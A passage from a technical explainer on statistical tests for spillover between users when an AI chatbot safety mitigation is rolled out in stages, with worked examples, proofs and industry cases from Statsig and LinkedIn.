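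How much a company gains from this depends on its question and the stage of the rollout. At 1%, nearly all the focal users it picks without looking at treatment assignments will be untreated anyway, but at 50%, half will have the mitigation. Those treated users help test the full no-spillover hypothesis, which covers both treated and control users, but they don't help if the company only wants to know what happens to control users.

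### Searching for usable users and assignments

Basse and colleagues designed their procedure for separate groups such as households. In *A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Randomization Tests of Causal Effects Under General Interference*, Puelz, Basse and colleagues (2021) automate the choice of focal users for any network or map. The analyst first names two exposures to compare, such as being untreated with a treated partner and being untreated with an untreated one. A computer then builds a table of users against possible assignments and marks the cells in which the user has one of the two exposures.

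With two pairs of accounts, 1–2 and 3–4, and one account treated at random, the table looks like this:

| | 1 treated | 2 treated | 3 treated | 4 treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account 1 | Has the mitigation | Treated partner | Untreated partner | Untreated partner |
| Account 2 | Treated partner | Has the mitigation | Untreated partner | Untreated partner |
| Account 3 | Untreated partner | Untreated partner | Has the mitigation | Treated partner |
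| Account 4 | Untreated partner | Untreated partner | Treated partner | Has the mitigation |

The computer looks for a set of users and a set of assignments such that each of those users has a usable exposure under each of those assignments. Graph theorists call this pair of sets a biclique. Accounts 1 and 4 form one with the assignments that treat 2 or 3, and accounts 2 and 3 form another with the assignments that treat 1 or 4. Each possible assignment belongs to exactly one of these bicliques. The analyst takes the biclique that contains the actual assignment and compares that assignment only with the others in the biclique. Here the biclique has only two assignments, so the p-value can't be lower than one half. A real test needs far more assignments.

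Finding the largest biclique is computationally hard, but an approximate answer still gives a valid test. Adding focal users can increase power, but it usually leaves fewer assignments under which all of them are usable, which can reduce power. In simulations with 300 people in 20 groups, Puelz and colleagues' method used about five focal people per group, compared with about one for the two earlier methods, and had more power. With 75 groups of four, the automatic search did worse than the earlier methods because it sometimes dropped whole groups. A version that used the known group structure to build the bicliques outperformed the earlier methods at every group size simulated.

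Puelz and colleagues developed the method with a policing experiment in Medellín, Colombia, in mind. The city has 37,055 street segments, and the experiment increased patrols on 384 of its 967 crime hotspots. Segments near the centre were much more likely than those on the outskirts to be close to a patrolled hotspot, so focal segments picked at random, or spread evenly over the map, would have given a weak test. Heavy sharers in a chatbot's contact network could cause the same problem, because almost every assignment gives them a treated contact.

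### Redrawing every user's assignment

*Unconditional Randomization Tests for Interference* (Zhong, 2025) presents a method that doesn't require choosing focal users. The method redraws everyone's assignment and, for each redraw, uses only the users who are untreated under both the actual and the redrawn assignment. If there is no spillover, these users' outcomes are the same under both assignments.

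For each redraw, Zhong computes two statistics from the same users. The first groups them by their exposure under the redrawn assignment, and the second groups them by their exposure under the actual assignment. The p-value is the share of redraws in which the first statistic is at least as large as the second. Comparing each redrawn statistic with the original one would not guarantee a valid test, because every redraw leaves a different set of users.

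Zhong's example has the same structure as the two pairs of accounts above. Four street segments form two adjacent pairs, 1–2 and 3–4. Police patrol segment 1, and segments 1 to 4 have 2, 4, 3 and 2 recorded crimes, respectively. The statistic is the average number of crimes on unpatrolled segments next to a patrolled one, minus the average on the other unpatrolled segments.

| Segment patrolled in the redraw | Segments compared | Grouped by the redraw | Grouped by the actual assignment |
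|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3, 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2, 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2, 3 | −1 | 1 |

In the second row, neither remaining segment is next to a patrolled one, so there is no difference to compute. Zhong sets both statistics to 2, the gap between the highest and lowest crime counts. This tie makes the test more conservative. The first column of results is at least as large as the second in two of the four rows, so the p-value is 0.5.

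The pairwise test has a weaker guarantee than the conditional tests. To be certain of rejecting a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, the analyst has to reject only when the p-value is 0.025 or less. In Zhong's simulations, the usual threshold of 0.05 also kept false rejections below 5%, but it would not in some contrived cases. Zhong also gives a more conservative version that is guaranteed to be valid with the usual threshold. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (2026) adapts the pairwise method to experiments that treat different shares of different groups, a design covered in the section on shared workspaces.

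Zhong used the method to reanalyse a policing experiment in Bogotá, where the city increased daily patrols from 92 to 169 minutes on 756 crime hotspots. Blattman and colleagues (2021) had originally analysed the experiment with Fisher's test, which assumes that patrols have no effect even on the streets that receive them. They found some evidence that the patrols pushed property crime into nearby streets, but none for violent crime. Zhong found evidence of displacement for violent crime, significant only at the 10% level, but none for property crime. Neither result is strong, but the difference shows that the choice of test can change a practical conclusion.

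### How much each test depends on a model

All of these tests assume that the company assigned the mitigation at random by a known rule. They differ in what else the analyst has to specify and in what happens if that specification is wrong.

| Test | What the analyst specifies | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Aronow; Athey and colleagues | A candidate exposure, for the statistic | Lower power |
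| Basse and colleagues | Separate groups and two exposures to compare | Lower power, and a rejection may not mean that the two exposures differ |
| Puelz and colleagues | Two exposures to compare, usually from a network or map | Lower power, and a rejection may not mean that the two exposures differ |
| Zhong | Distances between users | Lower power when testing for any spillover; the wrong hypothesis when testing for spillover beyond a set distance |

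The tests by Basse and colleagues and by Puelz and colleagues depend most on a model, because the exposures must be defined before the users and assignments can be chosen. A company might compare untreated users who have a treated contact with untreated users who have none, when the spillover actually comes from contacts of contacts. Puelz and colleagues caution that the test might then reject the null hypothesis because outcomes vary among users with no treated contact. The company would correctly conclude that spillover exists but misidentify its source. Its risk of detecting spillover when there is none would still be at most 5%, because without spillover an untreated user's outcome is the same under both exposures, however badly the company has defined them.

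If a company only wants to know whether there is spillover, Athey and colleagues' version is the best starting point, because it is easy to run and has the full 5% guarantee. A company with hundreds of thousands of accounts may be able to tolerate the power it loses by choosing focal users blindly. The other methods are more attractive when data are scarce or when the company has good reason to suspect a particular channel.

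### Using the result to choose the next analysis

A company that finds no spillover will probably then estimate the mitigation's effect as in an ordinary A/B test. Yanagi warns that using the first test's result to choose the second test can distort the second test's error rate. The assignments for which the first test does not reject the hypothesis of no spillover are not a random sample of all assignments, so the second test should compare the actual assignment only with others that would have given the same result in the first test.

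This is feasible if the spillover test does not reject. The assumption of no spillover and the null hypothesis of no direct effect together form Fisher's sharp null, so the analyst can rerun the spillover test on each redraw and discard the redraws in which it rejects. After a rejection, the analyst can no longer assume that other users' assignments don't matter. Yanagi's correction then requires a correctly specified exposure, which the spillover test did not need.

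## Combining stages when assignments are nested

A company that has reached the 50% stage also has outcomes for the same users at several earlier stages. Combining these stages can make a spillover test more powerful. Under nested assignment, the stages aren't separate experiments, since anyone treated at 10% is still treated at 25%, but Han and colleagues showed that the test stays valid if the analyst shuffles whole assignment histories between users instead of redrawing each stage.

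### How a rising threshold nests the stages

Han and colleagues' assignment rule is equivalent to holding a new lottery among the remaining control users at each stage. Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu (2022) describe a simpler method that avoids repeated lotteries in *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge*. The company gives each user a single random number between 0 and 1 and, at stage $k$, treats everyone whose number is at most $\pi_k$. A user with the number 0.17 is in the control group at the 10% stage and has the mitigation from the 25% stage onwards. One in six of the users above 0.10 is below 0.25, so a control user's chance of switching at the 25% stage is the same as in the lottery.

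In practice the number usually comes from a hash function, which turns text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. According to *How Evaluation Works*, the widely used experimentation platform Statsig combines the account's identifier with a string called a salt, hashes the result, and uses it to put the account in one of 10,000 buckets, so a 10% stage covers 1,000 buckets. Statsig's *FAQ* explains that raising the share from 10% to 20% keeps the original 10% and adds new users, while lowering it removes the newest users first.

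In *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025), OpenAI announced that it was buying the Statsig platform. OpenAI's job advertisement *Engineering Manager, Core Experimentation* says that teams across ChatGPT and Codex rely on Statsig to introduce new capabilities and to roll changes forward or back. Neither document mentions a particular safety mitigation.

Some rollouts turn out not to be nested. Optimizely's *How bucketing works* warns that changing the share of traffic in an experiment can move users to a different group. Statsig gives each new rule a new salt, so a company that created a new rule for its 25% stage would treat a new random quarter of its accounts, and about three-quarters of the accounts treated at 10% would lose the mitigation. Shuffling whole histories would still give a valid test, because it works whenever the company draws every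 user's history in the same way. But the analyst has to take the histories from logs of who actually had the mitigation, not from the rollout plan.

Reusing a salt from an earlier experiment causes a worse problem, because the same accounts get the treatment first in both experiments. Statsig lets administrators copy salts this way. If the earlier experiment had lasting spillover, the new test could detect it, and the company would attribute it to the new mitigation.

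### Testing with two stages

Han and colleagues' test for two stages differs from the single-stage test in how the analyst picks the focal users, what the statistic measures and how the redraws work.

1. List the unchanged users, who were either in the control group at both stages or treated at both. From this list, randomly pick focal users equal in number to half of all users. Everyone else is auxiliary, including every user who switched.
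2. For each focal user, subtract the first stage's outcome from the second's, and compute a statistic that links this change to the change in the user's candidate exposure.
3. Shuffle the assignment histories among the auxiliary users. Each history moves as a whole, so "control, then treated" passes from one user to another without coming apart.
4. Recompute the focal users' exposures at both stages, and then the statistic.
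5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and calculate the p-value as in the single-stage test.

One statistic they use is the absolute correlation between the two changes across focal users,

$$T=\left|\operatorname{Corr}\left(Y_{i,2}-Y_{i,1},\;H_{i,2}-H_{i,1}\right)\right|.$$

Another test statistic is the absolute value of the coefficient on the change in exposure in a regression that also includes the user's earlier exposure, number of contacts and background characteristics.

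Looking at changes helps because people differ widely in how much harmful material they request. Suppose eight focal accounts each share conversations with one auxiliary account. Four of the auxiliary accounts switch to treatment when the company expands the rollout from 25% to 50%, and the other four stay in the control group.

| Linked account | Harmful completions at 25% | Harmful completions at 50% | Change |
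|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | 2, 5, 9, 4 | 1, 3, 7, 2 | −1, −2, −2, −2 |
| Stays in control | 3, 6, 1, 8 | 3, 7, 1, 8 | 0, +1, 0, 0 |

At the 50% stage alone, the focal accounts whose links have the mitigation average 3.25 harmful completions, and the others average 4.75. Of the 70 ways to shuffle the histories, 44 give a difference in means at least that large, so the p-value is 0.63. Between stages, the first group's average changes by −1.75 and the second's by +0.25. Only 2 of the 70 shuffles give a difference at least that large, so the p-value is 0.029. The spillover is clear in the changes, but differences between heavy and light users obscure it at a single stage.

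Subtracting one stage's outcomes from the next stage's doesn't always reduce variance, because the change includes random noise from both stages. If outcomes have variance $\sigma^2$ at each stage and correlation $\rho$ between stages, the change has variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, which is less than $\sigma^2$ only if $\rho$ is above 0.5. The variance falls by 80% when $\rho$ is 0.9 but rises by 60% when $\rho$ is 0.2. Before the rollout, a company can estimate $\rho$ from two periods of silent scoring and decide whether to use changes.

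If a focal user's assignment changed between the stages, the change in that user's outcome would include the mitigation's direct effect, which could hide any spillover. Choosing focal users whose assignment stayed the same avoids most of this problem. The mitigation's effect on users who had it at both stages may still grow or fade, which is consistent with the no-spillover hypothesis.

### Testing with more stages

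The procedure for three or more stages is almost the same, except that the focal users must have had the same assignment at every stage and the analyst shuffles longer histories. With stages of 10%, 25% and 50%, for example, there are four possible histories. For three stages, Han and colleagues compute the statistic for each pair of stages and add up the results.

| History | Share of all users | Role in the test |
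|---|---|---|
| Control at all three stages | 50% | Focal or auxiliary |
| Control, control, treated | 25% | Auxiliary |
| Control, treated, treated | 15% | Auxiliary |
| Treated at all three stages | 10% | Focal or auxiliary |

Five-sixths of the unchanged users are in the control group, so the test mostly measures effects on people without the mitigation. When the rollout goes from 1% to 50%, that share is about 98%. A company that also wants to know whether treated users affect one another will learn little from a test that combines all the stages.

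Another option is to run a separate test at each stage and combine the p-values, but this is harder with nested assignments because the same people are treated at successive stages. A chance pattern at the 10% stage can reappear at the 25% stage, and standard ways of combining p-values would count it twice. Zhang and Zhao (2021), in *Multiple conditional randomization tests*, give conditions under which the p-values are close enough to independent to combine.

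A rollout can meet those conditions if the analyst picks the focal users before looking at assignments. To test each stage, the analyst then holds all earlier assignments fixed and redraws only which auxiliary users still in control switch at that stage, with the same probability as in the rollout. Suppose three such tests give p-values of 0.08, 0.11 and 0.09. None is significant on its own, but combining them with Fisher's method for independent tests gives a p-value of 0.027.

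Han and colleagues choose the focal users at random, so two analysts can get different p-values from the same data, and a dishonest one could keep redrawing the focal users until the p-value was low. Han and colleagues suggest repeating the whole test with many random choices of focal users and doubling the average p-value. The doubling is necessary because the repeated tests use the same data and may be strongly related.

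### Why nesting does not invalidate the test

The test requires users to be exchangeable, meaning that swapping two users' histories gives an assignment that was just as likely as the real one. The threshold rule ensures this, because each user's history depends only on that user's own random number and on thresholds that are the same for everyone. A user's assignments at different stages can depend on each other, and here they depend heavily. Someone treated at 10% is certain to have the mitigation at 25%, while someone in the control group at 10% has a one-in-six chance.

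The proof has four steps.

1. Before the rollout starts, every way of distributing a given set of histories among the users is equally likely.
2. If there is no spillover, the focal users' outcomes depend only on their own histories. Knowing those outcomes therefore reveals nothing about which auxiliary user has which history.
3. Knowing who the focal users are doesn't reveal it either. If $m$ of the $n$ users are unchanged, the chance of picking any particular focal group from among them is
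$$\binom{m}{n/2}^{-1}.$$
Shuffling histories among the auxiliary users leaves $m$ the same, so it leaves this chance the same.
4. Given the focal users, their histories and their outcomes, every way of distributing the remaining histories among the auxiliary users is therefore still equally likely. The actual one is no more likely than a shuffled one to give one of the largest statistics.

The third step would fail if the analyst favored unchanged users with many contacts who switched, because a shuffle would change which users those were. Athey and colleagues' procedures for picking well-placed focal users would cause the same problem if the analyst applied them to the list of unchanged users, because that list includes some auxiliary users and a shuffle changes which ones. The analyst can avoid this problem by picking focal users at random.

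Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, prove that randomly chosen shuffles give a valid test if the analyst picks them from a set that forms a mathematical group. Such a set includes the shuffle that leaves everyone in place, the reverse of each of its shuffles, and the result of applying any two of its shuffles in a row. All possible shuffles of the auxiliary users form a group, but "balanced" shuffles, in which exactly half of the newly treated users were treated in reality, do not. Hemerik and Goeman cite earlier work showing that using only balanced shuffles leads to too many false rejections.

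The proof doesn't use the values of $\pi_k$, so the test would still be valid if a software fault treated 9.7% of users when the company intended 10%, as long as the fault affected everyone's chances equally. The test is also valid if the company treats an exact number of users at each stage, an alternative that Cortez and colleagues consider. One user's treatment then slightly lowers everyone else's chances, so the histories are no longer independent, but they are still exchangeable.

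Chatbots add another kind of randomness, because the same prompt can produce a harmful reply one day and a refusal the next. Bhadra and Schweinberger explain that the tests remain valid when potential outcomes are themselves random, as long as the assignment doesn't depend on those outcomes.

### Why the analyst can't simply redraw the histories

In the single-stage test, the analyst redraws the auxiliary users' assignments by the company's original rule. Doing the same here would be a mistake, because the focal users are no longer a random sample of all users. When the company goes from 10% to 25%, 15% of users switch. The focal half contains none of them, so they are all in the auxiliary half, where they make up 30% of users.

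| History | All users | Auxiliary users in the rollout | Auxiliary users after a fresh redraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, control | 75% | 61.8% | 75% |
| Control, treated | 15% | 30% | 15% |
| Treated, treated | 10% | 8.2% | 10% |

A fresh redraw therefore halves the number of switchers. Suppose that 1,000 focal users each have one auxiliary contact, and no two share the same one. There is no spillover, but a news item leads every user to produce one more harmful completion at the second stage. The analyst's statistic is the total increase among focal users whose contact switched. In the real rollout about 300 contacts switched, so the total is about 300. In a fresh redraw about 150 switch, and the total rarely exceeds 185, so the test would almost certainly report spillover that didn't exist. If the analyst instead shuffles the actual histories, the total in the shuffles is also about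 300.

With other statistics, fresh redraws make the test too conservative. If the analyst regresses the change in outcome on whether the contact switched, the estimated coefficient varies more when switchers are rarer. The redrawn coefficients are then about 28% more spread out than they should be, so a test at the 5% level rejects a true null hypothesis only about 1% of the time and misses real spillover more often.

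Redrawing assignments from scratch fails because it breaks Basse and colleagues' rule for focal users chosen after the assignment. Shuffling the observed histories satisfies that rule without having to work out the correct distribution.

Fresh redraws are correct if the analyst picks the focal users before looking at assignments. The statistic can then leave out focal users who switched, because the test holds the focal users' histories fixed. But this loses information. When the rollout expands from 10% to 25%, only 42.5% of all users are usable focal users, instead of 50%, and only 15% of the auxiliary users are switchers, instead of 30%. If spillover is proportional to the share of contacts treated, this version has roughly half the information of Han and colleagues' test.

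### Which stages to combine

Half of all users can be focal only if at least half are unchanged, so the share treated can rise by at most 50 percentage points between the first and last stages in the test:

$$\pi_K-\pi_1\le\tfrac12.$$

A rollout from 1% to 50% barely meets this condition, and one from 10% to 75% does not. The company therefore has to run the test before the rollout nears completion. A smaller focal group would relax the limit, and the proof works for any group size that the analyst fixes in advance. However, fewer focal users usually means less statistical power.

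A two-stage test can become useless even before it reaches the limit. It compares focal users whose contacts switched with focal users whose contacts didn't, so the auxiliary group must contain many users who switch and many who don't. If $s$ is the share of auxiliary users who switch, the variation in switching is proportional to $s(1-s)$, which is greatest when $s$ is one half.

| Stages compared | All users who switch | Auxiliary users who switch | Variation, relative to the best case |
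|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 5% | 10% | 36% |
| 10% and 25% | 15% | 30% | 84% |
| 25% and 50% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 10% and 50% | 40% | 80% | 64% |
| 1% and 50% | 49% | 98% | 8% |

On the usual schedule, the best two stages to compare are 25% and 50%. Almost every auxiliary user switches between 1% and 50%, so shuffling their histories changes little. Including the stages in between restores much of the variation in those histories, because the auxiliary users then differ in when they switched.

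A different choice is best if the company wants to estimate the effect of full release. *Just Ramp-up* (2024) merges data from different stages to reduce the error in such estimates, and it recommends starting with the earliest and latest usable stages because exposure differs most between them. That method compares outcomes across stages, and its mathematical analysis assumes that users' responses don't otherwise change over time. The shuffling test compares focal users only with each other over the same period, so a news story that affects everyone equally can't produce a false result.

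Experimentation platforms also pool stages for ordinary effect estimates. Statsig's *Multiple rollout stages* says that the platform combines successive stages into one analysis as long as the share of users treated never falls and stays at or below 50%. With spillover, the pooled estimate can be hard to interpret because it averages gaps between treated and untreated users that differ from stage to stage.

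A test that covers several stages has to account for users who join or leave partway through. People who open accounts during the rollout have no outcomes at the earlier stages, so the simplest solution is to include only accounts that existed before the first stage. People who stop using the chatbot may have no outcomes at the later stages. Han and colleagues assume complete data and note that their tests also work if outcomes are missing completely at random. That is unlikely here, because a classifier's refusals may cause people to leave. But if the outcome is the number of harmful completions per account, no outcomes are missing, because an abandoned account has zero.

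### When the share treated differs between groups

Companies often release a change at different rates in different countries or on different subscription plans. Cloudflare's feature-release tool, Flagship, for example, lets a company apply a change to a chosen percentage of the users who meet certain conditions. When the rates differ, users in different groups have different chances of each assignment history, so they are no longer exchangeable.

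Suppose a company raises the share treated from 20% to 50% among business accounts, but only from 5% to 10% among personal accounts. Business users mostly share conversations with other business users, so their exposure rises much faster. If harmful completions fall in business accounts over the same weeks, perhaps because employers have introduced new rules on AI use, exposure and harm will be correlated even without spillover. Shuffling histories across all accounts would remove this correlation, so the actual data would look like evidence of spillover.

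The solution is to shuffle histories only among accounts of the same type. Business accounts exchange histories only with each other, so their contacts still switch more often than those of personal accounts in every shuffle. These restricted shuffles also form a mathematical group. The third step of the proof still holds because shuffling within business accounts leaves the number of unchanged business accounts the same. If the company started the rollout later in one region, the analyst should also shuffle that region's histories separately.

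The restriction reduces the test's power somewhat. If everyone on a plan got the mitigation at the first stage, shuffling within that plan changes nothing, because all its users have the same history. With many small groups, such as every combination of country, plan and device, few different shuffles may be left. The analyst should use only the groups for which the company set different rates or dates.

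### How much power the extra stages add

Han and colleagues tested their methods with simulated outcomes on a real social network, a September 2005 snapshot of Facebook friendships at Swarthmore College in the US. The network has 1,657 people and 61,049 friendships, or about 74 friends per person. They simulated a rollout with stages of 10%, 25% and 50%, repeated each setting 500 times, and used 200 redraws or shuffles per test.

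In the simpler of their two models, a person's outcome was

$$Y_{i,k}=C_i+2W_{i,k}+\theta H_{i,k}+\varepsilon_{i,k},$$

where $C_i$ is the sum of two personal characteristics that stay the same throughout, $\theta$ is the strength of the spillover, $H_{i,k}$ is the share of friends treated, and $\varepsilon_{i,k}$ is noise with a variance of 1. The correlation between a person's noise at different stages was 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. In the second model, spillover depended in a non-linear way on the number of treated friends.

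They compared a single-stage test at 50%, a two-stage test at 25% and 50%, and a test using all three stages. Power rose with the number of stages under both models, especially when the noise was highly correlated between stages. This fits the formula for the variance of a change, since subtracting one stage from another reduces the noise only when the correlation is above 0.5.

The regression statistic had more power than the simple correlation. Han and colleagues say this is because the regression removes variation due to personal characteristics. But in both models those characteristics are the same at every stage, so they already cancel out when the test subtracts one stage from another. A more likely reason, at least in the second model, is that the regression accounts for how many friends each person has. This matters because people with more friends gain more treated friends as the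 rollout expands.

The simulation favours the test in some ways. The analyst knows every friendship, and in the first model the candidate exposure is the one that generates the outcomes. The outcomes also vary smoothly, whereas most chatbot accounts produce no harmful completions.

The network is also a hard case because the share of friends treated varies little between users. With 74 friends, nearly everyone has about half of their friends treated at the 50% stage, and the standard deviation of that share is only about 6 percentage points. For someone who shares conversations with four people, it would be 25 points. Over the whole rollout, the average share rises from 10% to 50%, which is much larger than the differences between users at any one stage. To use that rise as evidence, the analyst would have to compare the same users at different times and make assumptions about how their outcomes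 would have changed without spillover.

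## Comparing the same users across stages

In an advertising experiment at LinkedIn, the gap between treated and control users shrank as the company raised the share treated. Experimenters often judged whether spillover was likely by looking at a plot of such gaps. Han and colleagues turned this judgement into a second test, which compares the gap between the same users at different stages. It doesn't need a contact list, and in simulations it detected spillover more often than shuffling histories between users did. But it depends on assumptions about how outcomes change over time that a safety rollout can easily break.

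### Swapping stages within pairs

With two stages, the test has five steps.

1. List the users who had the mitigation at both stages and those who had it at neither. Leave out everyone who switched.
2. Match each always-treated user with a different never-treated user. The matching can use only characteristics that the mitigation couldn't have changed, such as activity before the rollout.
3. Compute each pair's gap at each stage, which is the treated user's outcome minus the control user's. The statistic is the average change in the gap from the first stage to the second, ignoring its sign.
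4. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap both users' outcomes between the two stages. Then recompute the statistic.
5. Repeat step 4 many times, and calculate the p-value as in the single-stage test.

If $G_{j,k}$ is pair $j$'s gap at stage $k$ and there are $J$ pairs, the statistic is

$$T=\left|\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left(G_{j,2}-G_{j,1}\right)\right|.$$

Swapping a pair's stages turns a change of +2 into a change of −2. With two stages, the procedure is therefore a sign-flip test, which keeps the size of each pair's change and picks its sign at random.

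Suppose a company has eight pairs and counts harmful completions at the 25% and 50% stages. The gaps are negative because the treated users have fewer harmful completions.

| Pair | Gap at 25% | Gap at 50% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | −4 | +2 |
| 2 | −4 | −3 | +1 |
| 3 | −8 | −5 | +3 |
| 4 | −3 | −2 | +1 |
| 5 | −5 | −3 | +2 |
| 6 | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| 7 | −6 | −5 | +1 |
| 8 | −4 | −3 | +1 |

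The changes add up to 10, so the average change is 1.25. There are $2^8=256$ ways to choose the signs. If every sign were positive, the total would be 12, and making a change of size $s$ negative lowers the total by $2s$. The total is therefore at least 10 in six patterns, the one with every sign positive and the five where the only negative sign belongs to a change of size 1. Reversing all the signs in these patterns gives six more, with totals of −10 or less. So 12 of the 256 patterns are at least as extreme as the observed one, and the p-value is about 0.047.

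### What has to stay the same over time

The test makes two assumptions in addition to the no-spillover hypothesis. One is that there is no carry-over between stages. If $w_{\cdot k}$ lists everyone's assignments at stage $k$, then

$$Y_{i,k}(w)=Y_{i,k}(\tilde w)\quad\text{whenever } w_{\cdot k}=\tilde w_{\cdot k}.$$

In other words, outcomes at the 50% stage depend on who has the mitigation then, not on who had it earlier. The other assumption is a time fixed effect, meaning that the passage of time adds the same amount to everyone's outcome:

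$$Y_{i,k}(w_{\cdot k})=\alpha_i(w_{\cdot k})+u_k+\varepsilon_{i,k}(w_{\cdot k}).$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is user $i$'s usual outcome under a given assignment, $u_k$ is the effect of stage $k$ on every user, and $\varepsilon_{i,k}$ is random noise with mean zero. The noise must have the same distribution at every stage and be independent across stages and users.

If there is no spillover, $\alpha_i$ depends only on whether user $i$ has the mitigation. The gap between a treated user $i$ and a control user $j$ is then

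$$Y_{i,k}-Y_{j,k}=\alpha_i(1)-\alpha_j(0)+\varepsilon_{i,k}(1)-\varepsilon_{j,k}(0).$$

The time effect $u_k$ cancels out, and only the noise differs between stages. Because the noise has the same distribution at each stage, the gaps were just as likely to occur in the opposite order. The mitigation can help some users more than others, but its effect on each user has to stay the same across stages.

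The earlier tests are valid because the company randomly assigned users. A company doesn't randomly choose which week has 25% of users treated and which has 50%, so the validity of a test that swaps stages depends on the noise instead. Swapping stages is more like shuffling patients' arrival months in the Australian hospital trial.

Poor matching makes the test less powerful but not invalid, and Han and colleagues note that even random matching works. But matching on outcomes during the rollout would cause false rejections. Suppose treated users average 4 harmful completions and control users average 10, and the analyst matches a treated user with a control user because both had 4 at the first stage. The control user probably had an unusually quiet week and will have more at the next stage, so the gap will widen even without spillover.

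With three or more stages, the analyst matches every user treated for at least two stages with a user who stays in the control group throughout. The analyst then shuffles each pair's outcomes only among the stages at which the treated user had the mitigation, because including an earlier stage would mix the mitigation's own effect into the change in the gap. In a rollout of 10%, 25% and 50%, a user treated from the start has three outcomes to shuffle, and a user treated from 25% has two.

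Independence across stages matters more in this version. With two stages, noise can persist from one stage to the next as long as its two values are equally likely in either order. With three, the noise may be more similar in neighbouring stages than in distant ones. For example, if a pair's gaps have a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring stages and 0.64 between the first and third, a test at the 5% level based on the change from first to third would reject a true null hypothesis about 10% of the time.

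### Why comparing stages can reveal more

If users have $d$ contacts each and a share $\pi$ of all users is treated, the share of contacts treated varies between users with a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{d}}.$$

On the Swarthmore network, this is only about 6 percentage points at the 50% stage, while expanding the rollout from 25% to 50% raises the average share by 25 points. The advantage is smaller if people share conversations with only a few others.

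Comparing stages may also reveal spillover through retraining, which a test within a single stage can't detect because it reaches every user equally.

However, the average gap changes only if spillover affects treated and control users differently. If fewer harmful prompts circulate and both groups have two fewer harmful completions, the gap stays the same. The test treats the fall as part of the time effect $u_k$ and misses the spillover.

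Han and colleagues compared their two tests on the Swarthmore network with stages of 10%, 25% and 50%. The simpler of their two models for this comparison was

$$Y_{i,k}=C_i+2W_{i,k}+\theta(1+2W_{i,k})H_{i,k}+\varepsilon_{i,k},$$

where the symbols have the same meaning as in their other simulation. Swapping stages within pairs had more power than shuffling histories, under both this model and a non-linear one. Matching people on personal characteristics and number of friends worked better than matching them at random, especially in the non-linear model.

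The comparison favours the new test in two ways. First, the factor $1+2W_{i,k}$ makes spillover three times as strong for treated users as for control users, so the average gap grows by $0.8\theta$ between the 10% and 50% stages. Under the model in Han and colleagues' other simulation, spillover would be equally strong for both groups and the average gap would not change. Second, the simulated outcomes satisfy the assumptions about time, so the results don't show how often the test would give false alarms when those assumptions fail.

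### How LinkedIn uses the test

LinkedIn uses the test in its advertising market, where budgets cause spillover. *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (Liu, Mao and Kang, 2020) gives the example of an advertiser who pays $20 for each ad shown and already spends a full budget of $100. If LinkedIn gets better at choosing whom to show the ads to, treated members will see more of them and control members fewer. An A/B test will show an increase in revenue, but releasing the change to everyone can't raise revenue because the advertiser has no more money to spend.

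LinkedIn divides the market into two halves with separate budgets, so that treated and control members don't compete for the same money. Liu and colleagues found this design up to 30 times more powerful than alternatives. But when Han and colleagues wrote, the system could run only one experiment at a time, and teams waited weeks for a turn.

The swapping test helps LinkedIn decide which experiments go first. The company releases features to 1%, 5%, 10% and 25% of users before the 50% stage, where it normally measures their effects. After the 25% stage, it runs the test on the two most recent stages and ranks experiments by p-value. Experimenters can also supply a network and use the other tests.

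In the experiment with the shrinking gap, LinkedIn had improved the member information that advertisers use for targeting. At first, the few treated members attracted more ads than control members. As LinkedIn treated more members, the treated group had to share much the same advertising budget, so their advantage shrank. Han and colleagues compared the 10% and 25% stages and got p-values of 0.002 and 0.027 for two outcomes. They chose this experiment because they expected spillover, so it doesn't show how often the screening gives false alarms.

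Ranking by p-value also favours large experiments over those with the most spillover. With four times as many pairs, a change in the gap half as large gives about the same p-value. Screening at the 25% stage can miss spillover that begins later. *Modeling Interference Using Experiment Roll-out* (Boyarsky, Namkoong and Pouget-Abadie, 2023) gives the extreme case of spillover that appears only once 51% of users are treated, which no data from earlier stages could reveal.

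### How a safety rollout can break the assumptions

A large chatbot has so many users that even a slight change in the gap can be statistically significant. With 100,000 pairs and a standard deviation of 2 in the change per pair, an average change of about 0.012 harmful completions is enough to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level. Small violations of the assumptions can therefore lead to a rejection even when there is no spillover.

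The mitigation itself may change between stages, which would violate the assumption behind this comparison. Anthropic announced changes to its safety classifiers three times in the summer of 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a stricter classifier announced on 30 June blocked a reported way around its cybersecurity safeguards more than 99% of the time, but also flagged more harmless coding requests. In August, Anthropic announced a looser biology classifier. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

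If a company loosens a classifier in this way between two stages, the gap between treated and control users changes even without spillover. Suppose the classifier wrongly blocks 20 harmless requests per 10,000 conversations among treated users and none among control users. Cutting those blocks by 85%, as with the biology classifier, would shrink the gap from 20 to 3. Keeping the scoring classifier fixed doesn't solve this, because the treatment itself has changed.

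News can also change the gap. If a website publishes a way to get past the classifier, harmful completions will rise among treated users but not among control users, who have no classifier to get past. Even an event that raises everyone's requests by the same proportion can break the assumption, because the time effect has to add the same amount to each user's outcome. For example, if a news story doubles every user's harmful requests, treated users might go from 4 harmful completions to 8 and control users from 10 to 20, which widens the gap from 6 to 12.

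Stages of different lengths have the same effect. If one stage lasts three days and the next lasts a week, all the counts will more than double, and so will the gap. The analyst should compare periods of equal length that cover the same days of the week.

Users may also adapt. Some will learn to rephrase blocked requests and others will give up, so the mitigation's effect may grow or fade over several weeks. In *Novelty and Primacy*, Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) detect this kind of adaptation at Microsoft with nearly the same statistic that Han and colleagues use. They subtract the change in the control group's average from the change in the treated group's, over a period when the share of users treated stays the same.

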